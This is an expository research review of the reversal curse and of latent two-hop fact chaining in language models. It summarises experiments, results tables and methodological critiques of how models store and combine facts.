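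Other parts of the setup stayed fixed. Every model generated text from left to right, learned the facts from isolated sentences during fine-tuning, and had to produce the answer in the test without writing out steps or choosing from a list of options. Later experiments changed each of these conditions, and some changes made a large difference.

### Tom Cruise's mother

The best-known evidence for the curse comes from questions about real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each of these parents, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son.

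The two percentages cover different sets of questions. The researchers asked the reverse question only where GPT-4 had already answered the forward one, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. Choosing the pairs this way exaggerates the gap. But the 33% is generous, because it is a pass@10 score, which counts a question as a success if at least one of ten tries is right.

Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative, since they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. They suspect that the text put the celebrity before the parent far more often than the reverse. In the forum post announcing the paper, they added that GPT-4 could sometimes answer the Tom Cruise question with a different prompt. The 2026 survey by Song and colleagues still illustrates the curse with this example. The invented celebrities are a better example, because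 the researchers controlled which order appeared in the training data.

### Why training in one direction need not help in the other

Suppose for simplicity that A and B are single tokens. Training on "A is B" then raises the sum

log p(A) + log p(is | A) + log p(B | A is)

The reverse question depends on p(A | B is), which is not in the sum. Training raises this probability only if the updates that make B more likely after "A is" also happen to make A more likely after "B is".

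This can look like a violation of Bayes' rule, by which

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

so that p(A | B) rises with p(B | A) if p(A) and p(B) stay the same. But the rule applies to a single distribution over pairs. A language model gives probabilities to strings of text, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. The model can give one a high probability and the other almost none without breaking any law of probability.

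When a training step makes B more probable after "A is", it can also add information about B to the network's internal representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would be useful too, but the step uses B only as the prediction target and doesn't train the network to recover A from it. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the update "myopic", though they offer this explanation as a sketch. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation for why left-to-right training teaches a fact in only one direction.

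*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a proof for a simplified network, in which one block of a weight matrix stores the forward facts and a different block would have to store their reverses. If the training data contain only forward facts, the reverse block stays at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question gets no advantage over the wrong ones. The theorem does not cover data that include some facts in both orders, as Berglund and colleagues' data did.

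Reversing a fact given in the prompt is a different problem, because both names are already in the input. Suppose the prompt contains the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, followed by the question of who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Attention heads can find the earlier mention of the title and copy the name beside it, much as the heads that Baherwani and colleagues studied copied a repeated string, so no weight has to store the link between the two. When Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed them with 100% accuracy, apart from one score of 96.67% for the smallest.

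Some models fail to reverse a fact even when it is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, given a sentence about a father and son, strongly preferred the wrong name when completing the reversed statement. Mistral-7B, a larger and later model, did much better.

The GPT-3 results therefore contradict the claim that these models "cannot reason that B is A", since the models did so whenever the fact was in the prompt. The results support the narrower claim that training on a fact in one order fails to store it in a form the model can use in the reverse order. The paper's first abstract included the phrase "a basic failure of logical deduction", but the later abstract does not.

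### Objections to the finding

People seldom ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, so a model has little chance to learn the answer from ordinary text. That may well explain the celebrity result, and it is close to Berglund and colleagues' own explanation. It cannot explain the result with invented people, who appeared in neither order before fine-tuning. Critics also argue from this rarity that the curse hardly matters, because any fact people care about will eventually appear in both orders. The result with invented people cannot settle that argument. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reply in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even in text from the whole internet, many facts appear rarely or only once, and so in only one order. A recent scientific result could easily be one of them.

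Another objection is that "A is B" often does not state an identity. A model that reversed "a robin is a bird" would wrongly learn that every bird is a robin. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) avoids the problem by defining the curse through inverse relations, so that the counterpart of "is the mother of" is "is the child of". In the fictitious data, the researchers intended each description to fit exactly one person, which makes the reversal valid. Even a loose association between name and description should have made the right name more probable than a random one, but the right name was no more probable.

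Privacy training could produce spurious failures in the celebrity test. The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son* describes how GPT-4 declined to name Pfeiffer's son out of respect for the privacy of "non-public persons". Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models without such training, and they were also much better at naming parents than children. Privacy is an even less likely explanation for the failures on fictitious facts, because the models in that test had not been trained to refuse questions and readily named the invented people when the question followed the order of the training text.

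### Facts learned in pretraining

A short round of fine-tuning might store facts less flexibly than pretraining does. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. The models practised reverse questions about half the people and were tested on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero even when a question supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Larger models and data on up to five million people did not help. Accuracy rose only when the training text put some attributes before the name, so that the question no longer reversed the order seen in training.

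Pretrained commercial models showed a similar pattern. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the preceding verse by writing out steps. It recalled the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recited the verse with that number, so every retrieval ran in a familiar direction.

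Golovneva and colleagues instead trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed, so that the models also had to predict A after seeing B. The version that worked best on invented data kept names in their normal word order. On a task with artificial symbols, models trained the ordinary way scored 0%, even though half of the pairs appeared in both directions, while models trained with reversed text that preserved names scored 100%. When the reversal also changed the word order within names, accuracy on five-word names fell to 2%.

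On the biographies, the name-preserving method raised recall of full names from 0% to 99% when the question gave all the attributes, but recall stayed at zero when the question gave only the birth date. In the reversed text, the name came after all the other attributes, so the model had learned to produce the name from the whole set and not from any single attribute.

The gains on real knowledge were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and gave them ten tries to name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent. Training on a mixture of reversed texts, a small part of which kept names intact, raised success from 3.9% to 10.4% compared with ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Success in the easier direction, naming a celebrity's parent, stayed about the same, at 3.8% against 3.9%.

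### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues had tested one fact at a time in the prompt, which is easier for a model than finding that fact among thousands. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by either giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire celebrity training set in its prompt or fine-tuning it on that set. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when they were in the prompt but scored near zero after fine-tuning.

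That near-zero score partly reflects a bias. For each description, the test compared the probabilities of four names, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model preferred names that had been completions in training, and those were wrong. The score is good evidence that the model failed to use the reversed fact, but it doesn't reliably measure how weak the association was.

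Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. After this training, the model could reverse facts almost as well as when they were in the prompt. It could already infer the reverse of a fact while reading it, and ordinary training could store that inference once it was written out in the data.

Fine-tuning on facts in one order sometimes helped a model answer questions in the reverse order, but only a little. In a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names, the fine-tuned model answered reversed questions somewhat better than chance. Other training sentences may have helped it indirectly. If the model learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it could use the fact about wings to connect eagles back to birds. Isolated facts about celebrities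 don't allow such indirect connections, so they are a clean test of reversal but don't resemble most human knowledge.

### Open questions and multiple choice

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) kept the fictitious facts and the fine-tuning but changed the form of the answer. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then gave them descriptions and asked for the matching names, either as open questions or as multiple choice with four options.

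| Order in training | Open question | Four options in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3% to 3.9% | 64.8% to 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6% to 94.2% | 22.3% to 31.4% |

Adding answer options let the models that had learned the name first answer correctly where they had otherwise failed. The same options lowered the other models' accuracy to about the level of guessing, although those models could answer the question without options.

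To find out why, Lin and colleagues had four of the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models nearly always began with a name, even when the question contained only a description. When the prompt lists names, a model can recall the description that goes with each one and pick the match. That works only if the name came first in training. Lin and colleagues see the multiple-choice success as evidence that the models understand the equivalence of A and B, but it is at least as good evidence that the options turned a reverse question into several forward ones.

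This also explains why Lampinen and colleagues found near-zero accuracy on another test with four candidate names. They compared the model's probabilities for the names without showing it the names, so it had none to start from.

### Why the two directions stay apart

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether the usual design of language models rules out reversal. They trained standard networks on invented facts, showing most in both directions and the rest in only one, then tested the missing reverses. When each person or relation was represented by a single vector instead of a name made of tokens, the networks reversed facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure gives 1 if the right answer comes first in the model's ranking, ½ if it comes second, and so on, averaged over the questions. The figures are somewhat inflated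 because Wang and Sun reported the best result on the test questions from any point in training.

When they gave the same people names of two tokens, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Wang and Sun propose two reasons. A network represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce it, and may never connect the two. People with similar names also interfere with each other during training. If a and b are the internal vectors of two people, and α and β are the activations that produce them, one training step changes a by

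Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. Only the first term serves person a. The second comes from person b, and it grows with the overlap αᵀβ between the activations.

A network redesigned to predict the answer's internal representation instead of its tokens could reverse facts, but it did this less well as it got deeper or as more people shared a first or last name. Adding memory layers that kept the names apart improved its performance further. Wang and Sun concede that they had to know in advance where the network represents each person, and that their solution suits only this task. Their results still show that the usual network design can learn reversal in principle.

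Some models learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared such models with left-to-right ones, including Gemma-3 4B. With ordinary training, the left-to-right models stayed near 0% on reversed questions. In modified training, they saw each sentence with a part blanked out, followed by the full sentence, so they had to predict A after seeing B. The table gives the share of reversed questions that each kind of model answered correctly.

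| Facts | Fill-in model | Left-to-right model with blanked copies | Either model if A was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

As the last column shows, seeing the text on both sides helped only when training also required the model to predict A from B. BERT's score of 86.4% on the celebrities also conflicts with a claim by Allen-Zhu and Li. They had written that a fill-in model such as BERT would not solve the problem because it was already poor at recalling the biographies they tested it on in the forward direction. The celebrity facts, however, were much simpler than those in the biographies.

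Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations of each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier found no consistent way to get from one to the other. The models seem to have stored them separately, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. If so, these methods correct the model's answers without making it infer one direction from the other, and the same may be true of training on reversed text.

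### Frontier models in 2026

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a question as direct if its answer came after the thing it asked about in the source passage, and as reverse if the answer came before. To separate missing facts from failed recall, they first checked whether a model could supply the fact when given the original passage up to where the fact appeared. Of the facts that passed this check, GPT-5 without written reasoning recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions.

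With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it already holds. The model might do this by writing down candidate names and checking each in the forward direction, as GPT-4 did with verse numbers.

In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it. The experiment by Lin and colleagues weakens that inference, since a model given the options can answer correctly with forward recall alone.

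The nine-point gap is far smaller than the gap of more than 96 points that Berglund and colleagues found for some of their invented facts, but the two tests measure different things. A fact from Wikipedia may well appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so a frontier model may have learned both directions separately. GPT-5's 74% therefore doesn't show that it can reverse a fact seen in training in only one order. In the 2026 experiments that controlled the order, left-to-right training still produced almost no reversal, but the largest model had four billion parameters. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a frontier model on new facts in one order, then asking for the reverse with reasoning off and on.

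## Two-step questions put to trained models

A two-hop question requires a model to combine two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder, and from Wonder to his mother, Lula. A model with the reversal curse, which has trouble using a fact in an unfamiliar direction, could still answer because the question uses both facts in their familiar direction. Models usually succeed if they write down the middle step. When they have to answer immediately, their scores range from chance to more than 80%, depending largely on which facts the researchers use and how the models learned them.

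In 2022, Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and general knowledge. They measured the *compositionality gap*, the proportion of questions on which a model gets both individual facts right but the combined answer wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports the same gap in newer models, on tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author or the capital of the country where a park is located.

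The gap counts only questions where the model gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately, so missing knowledge cannot explain these failures. The successes are harder to interpret because any of them might come from a shortcut.

### Looking for the bridge entity inside the network

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each of the two steps in the activations of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 questions of 52 types, such as those asking for the mother of a song's singer.

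To test the first step, identifying the singer, the researchers took the activations at the end of the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted them into next-token probabilities, which the network itself does only after its last layer. They used the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described Wonder. If the network identifies the singer, the original wording should give the higher score. In the later layers, the original wording scored higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

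To test the second hop, the researchers altered the activations to raise the recall score and checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 60% of cases, against 50% by chance. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of cases, so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones.

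Results varied widely between question types, which the averages don't show. For up to 23% of the types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggest this might reflect a fundamental limit of the architecture or pretraining, but they also expect their method to miss reasoning spread over several layers and tokens.

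Their method compares a model's predictions with what the same model outputs about Wonder's mother, so it works even if that output is wrong. For the same reason, the method does not show whether the model answers correctly, or whether the route they traced determines the answer.

### Removing the shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested answers instead, after removing questions that a model could get right without working through both steps. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer correctly because many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, or because the United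 States is a common answer to questions about countries.

To block the first shortcut, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names. To block the second, they gave each model the question without the name, asking only about the year "the person" was born. If the model got both versions right, they excluded that question from its score. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates.

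The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. A model's score is the share of two-hop questions it answers correctly, counting only those for which it knows both facts. The two best of 41 models scored as follows.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The paper's abstract gives rounded figures of 80% for countries and 5% for years. The overall score is close to the score for years because 6,975 of the questions have a year in the middle and only 166 have a country. The same models would have scored about 45% on a dataset with equal numbers of each. The filter caused much of this imbalance, since people and universities often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries.

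The type of bridge may not be the only reason for the contrast, because the second fact changes along with it. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, while most of the year questions ask who won something, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in a given year. GPT-4o could recall the facts in both groups and reached 92.8% overall when it wrote out its steps, so the year questions were hard mainly when it had to answer at once. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. They also examined a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and found internal representations of the bridge entity more often when it was a country.

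On a similar set of questions without the filters, the average score was about three times as high. Some of that difference may be because the filtered questions involved more obscure people. The same paper reported that 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had used were open to the first shortcut, because the starting point and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a public training corpus. This does not prove that a model used the shortcut, but it means that a correct answer is not clear evidence of reasoning.

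For most models, nobody outside the developer can search the training text, so Yang and colleagues relied on public collections and a check with Google Search. OLMo 7B is an exception, because its developers published its training data in order. OLMo could recall both facts needed for 110 suitable two-hop questions at some point in training, and it answered 13 of those questions correctly at some point. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the single facts before the combination, even though the starting point and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. The success rate is low and the model is small, but the result is good evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce some ability to chain facts.

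### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triples, like the one about Russ, his wife Hay and her birthplace, Showing, so they did not need to search training text for the facts. For 450 triples, the fine-tuning data contained both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. These examples were meant to teach the models to answer this kind of question by chaining facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 questions and answers.

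The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy without steps was at chance. Exact match could have missed partial success, so for the two open models the researchers also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses stayed nearly equal throughout training, so the models had not begun to favour the right answers.

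Because of these results, the researchers titled the first version of their paper *The Two-Hop Curse*. They then tested two possible explanations on Llama 3 8B.

The first concerns the order of the network's layers. Information passes through the layers once, from first to last, so the network has to retrieve Hay from Russ before it can retrieve Showing from Hay. If it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it has already passed that layer by the time it needs the fact. With facts stored at random, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%. The researchers forced the right order by training only the early layers on the first facts and only later layers on the second, but accuracy without written steps did not improve, and the loss stayed close to chance.

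The second possible explanation is that the network never identifies the bridge entity. They added a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss is low when the activations after the tenth of 32 layers represent the bridge entity at the end of its description, and c sets how much this loss counts. The models learned to represent the bridge entity on the training questions but not on new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not rise. Balesni and colleagues point out that the bridge loss rewarded the models for finding the bridge entity, not for using it to look up the second fact. The failure is therefore evidence against these two remedies, but a different kind of training might still work.

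### Facts in one document or one prompt

Models did better when the two facts appeared together. In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same fine-tuning document, always in logical order. In another, they skipped fine-tuning and put the facts about the relevant couple and ten others in Llama 3 8B's prompt, in random order. The model scored above chance in both experiments without writing out steps.

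The fine-tuning success is weaker evidence than the prompting success. In the prompt, the model has both facts and only needs to combine them. In the fine-tuning experiment, Russ and Showing appear in the same document, so the model could learn to associate them directly without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues mention this possibility.

When the researchers put facts about three other couples between the two relevant facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, it fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers. A reader objected that a model could beat chance by naming any city from the right document. One of the three researchers agreed that they should have compared the result with that baseline, and was somewhat sympathetic to the view that the same-document result probably wasn't true reasoning.

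The reader then used a different seed to rerun the version with three other couples and got about 25%, compared with the researchers' reported average of about 5% over three seeds. The reader took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning, but each document in that version names four cities, so a model that remembered the document and picked one of its cities at random would also score 25%. Results also differed widely between seeds, so a single run is weak evidence either way.

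### One invented fact and one real one

The last experiment by Balesni and colleagues provides their best evidence that models can chain facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on only the first fact, for example that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. The model had already learned the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, in pretraining. No pretraining text could have connected Nadia with Odersky, and the fine-tuning data did not either.

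The researchers made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts and asked 63 types of question about them. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real facts needed for the second step. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out steps, which is roughly a third of those it could have answered by combining facts it knew. The results varied a good deal by question type.

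The researchers write that shortcuts could not produce a score above chance here. That may be slightly too strong, because in one of their examples Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a name gives no such clue to a favourite programming language. The loss was also much lower on the right answers than on shuffled ones, so the model was not just guessing common answers.

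It is still unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to produce Hay as an answer from "Russ's spouse is Hay", and to use Hay as a starting point from "Hay was born in Showing". The two representations of Hay may not match, much as Wang and Sun proposed for the reversal curse. Scala appears many times in both roles in the pretraining data, so the model may form one representation that works for both. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did check the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of several wordings, and none of these explained the difference. They did not try the opposite combination, with a real first fact and an invented second one.

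### Facts linked by a number

In January 2026, a researcher published a test that used only real facts but linked them in ways ordinary text seldom does. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model has surely learned both facts, but few documents are likely to connect them.

The researcher generated the questions from templates. The first step produces a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to identify a chemical element, a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Some questions add a further step, such as finding the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. The researcher chose templates with many possible answers, so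 that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so the questions were sound, at least for that model.

Without reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Later models did much better, particularly with *filler tokens*, extra tokens with no information about the problem. As filler, the researcher placed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question.

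| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Filler can help because the network does some computation at every token of the prompt. Three hundred more tokens give it more places to work on the answer, although each pass still uses the same number of layers and the model writes no intermediate steps. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work in which models needed special training to use filler, whereas these models benefited just from having it in the prompt.

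No model scored much above chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro could make each link between facts 60% of the time, it would answer 36% of the three-hop questions and 22% of the four-hop ones. It actually answered 34% of the three-hop questions, but far fewer than 22% of the four-hop ones. The number of steps that fit into one pass may therefore limit the model, in addition to the chance of an error at each step. The models also did better when they had to add several separately recalled numbers than when they had to chain the same number of facts, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to recall facts in sequence.

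The choice of facts affected the comparison between models. On a set of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, cutting Gemini's lead from 29 points to one. The researcher tentatively attributes this to Gemini being unusually good at recalling who won awards, which the easier set did not ask about.

Gemini 3 Pro may also have used reasoning to answer, because users cannot switch its reasoning off. The researcher gave it 20 worked examples, supplied the beginning of its reply so that it would continue straight to the answer, and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. The service that relayed the replies might still have left out some reasoning. The researcher put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. Gemini's near-chance results on four-hop questions support that judgment,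 since hidden reasoning should have helped there too. The unusual procedure could also have lowered the scores. The same work included questions from a public 2023 forecast, which predicted that models would continue to struggle with such combinations.

### Newer models and longer chains

In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 questions by hand to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran each one at least 20 times on each model. In four of the questions, the model has to identify a capital, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. These four differ in how much work it takes to identify the capital.

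| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's score fell with each added step, as expected if it were working through the chain. It did at least as well as Sol on each of the 24 questions. The software interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Subramani calls the comparison unsystematic, and a handful of handwritten questions cannot establish a general success rate. But the questions are new and odd enough that Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

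Astra may also be a *looped* network, which sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. Subramani says it is, but Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats this as a rumour. Looping would give Astra more sequential steps without any written text, so if Astra is looped, its results do not show that ordinary networks can chain as many facts in one pass.

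*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on "n-hop lookup", a task with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The task comes from a collection assembled for Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which used prompts and output restrictions to stop models from reasoning before they answered. If the task supplies the facts to look up, as its name suggests, it tests whether models can chain facts together but not whether they can recall them.

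Five hundred filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points but made no clear difference on a test about what characters in a story believe. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, as few as ten filler tokens lowered its score by about 14 points. A tester who wants to show that a model cannot do something therefore has to try several amounts of filler, including none.

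*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found that language models chain facts given in the prompt much more reliably than facts from memory. The researchers tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used only chains for which the model could recall every fact. To test chaining from the prompt, they replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains, so that the model could not rely on memorized facts. The three models they report in detail, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, chained two facts from the prompt 100% of the time. From memory, they chained two facts 37% to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time.

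The memory scores may still reflect some shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that should have been separate steps, but they did not search training text for documents that mentioned both, a check used for SOCRATES. Models may therefore chain facts from memory less often than the scores suggest, which would widen the gap between prompt and memory.

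Models can fail two-step questions even when the prompt contains the necessary facts. In another test, the same models were given a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. They could name a direct neighbour of a given point almost every time, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. A random guess at the two-step question would be right about one time in seven. This task is harder than following a chain of named relations, because the model has to find the points two steps away and exclude any that are also directly connected. Performance also depends on training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) pretrained models from scratch, and they barely beat guessing on a simple two-hop question with its facts in the prompt.

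### What each design can rule out

Each of these designs excludes some explanations for a model's success or failure and leaves others open.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap | That the model failed because it did not know the facts | That it succeeded because it had read the answer |
| Tracing the bridge entity | That the model never represents the bridge | That some other route determines its answer |
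| Real facts filtered for shortcuts | Most successes from association or guessing | That other kinds of facts would give very different scores |
| Two invented facts in separate documents | Success from earlier text | That fine-tuning stored the facts in a form the model cannot chain |
| Two invented facts in one document | That the model needs real facts to score above chance | That it linked the first name directly to the answer |
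| One invented fact and one real one | That the model had already read the combined answer | That it fails on many other combinations |
| Real facts linked by a number | Most memorised combinations | Hidden reasoning, if users cannot switch it off |
| Facts in the prompt | Failure to recall the facts | That the model cannot chain facts from memory |

The results do not contradict each other when the claims are this specific. OLMo's 13 successes and the experiments with one invented fact support the claim that models *can* chain facts without writing them down. The 5% on year questions and the 20% with one invented fact show that the models of 2024 did not do this reliably. The failure with two invented facts is also real, but it was found in models up to GPT-4o, for facts they learned separately in fine-tuning.

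The results from 2026 show a large improvement on real facts, but they do not show whether newer models have overcome that failure. Gemini 3 Pro learned its facts about elements and award winners in pretraining, where each fact may have appeared in many contexts. A company that fine-tunes a model on two new facts in separate documents still has little reason to expect the model to combine them unless the model writes out the steps.

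## Two-step reasoning in models trained from scratch

Balesni and colleagues controlled the invented facts they added in fine-tuning, but not the earlier pretraining. Other researchers train a small network from random parameters, using only facts about an invented world. They therefore know every fact in the training data and every combination in which those facts appeared. These networks also need little enough compute that researchers can retrain them many times, changing one thing at a time.

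These worlds, however, are unlike ordinary text. In the most common version, each fact is a relation between two entities paired at random. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, chose parents and children independently, so a person's child need not have that person as a parent. Random pairing removes shortcuts, such as a surname that hints at a birthplace, but also regularities that a commercial model may well use. Most of the networks also have far fewer than a billion parameters. A success therefore shows that this kind of network can learn to chain facts from suitable data, while a failure is evidence only about the data and network sizes tested. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, call their results "preliminary guidance" on large language models.

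### Four kinds of test

Training data can contain two facts separately without any two-hop example that uses them. Suppose the data contain the facts that Ada's boss is Ben and that Ben's doctor is Cleo, and the test question is "Who is the doctor of Ada's boss?" The first hop is *seen* if some two-hop training example starts with Ada's boss but continues to something else, such as the boss's birthplace. The second hop is seen if some two-hop training example reaches Ben by another route and then continues to his doctor, as in "the doctor of Dan's brother". Each hop can be seen or unseen, which gives four kinds of test, and in all four the full question is absent from the training data.

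*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced a world, copied by several later studies, of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. The network learned every fact individually, but the two-hop training examples used only 95% of them. Since the links are random, the possible two-hop questions divide roughly as follows.

| First hop | Second hop | Possible questions |
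|---|---|---|
| From the 95% | From the 95% | 722,000 |
| From the other 5% | From the 95% | 38,000 |
| From the 95% | From the other 5% | 38,000 |
| From the other 5% | From the other 5% | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues tested only the first and last kinds. Their "out-of-distribution" questions had two unseen hops, so the researchers could not tell which hop caused a failure.

### Success long after memorization

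After about 14,000 training steps, an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions with both hops seen. With roughly 50 times as much training, it approached 100% on those new questions too, a delayed success that researchers call *grokking*. A team that stopped at 14,000 steps could have reported that transformers memorize two-hop answers and cannot chain facts. On questions with neither hop seen, the model still failed after two million steps.

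How soon the network generalized depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts and examples at a fixed ratio did not have this effect.

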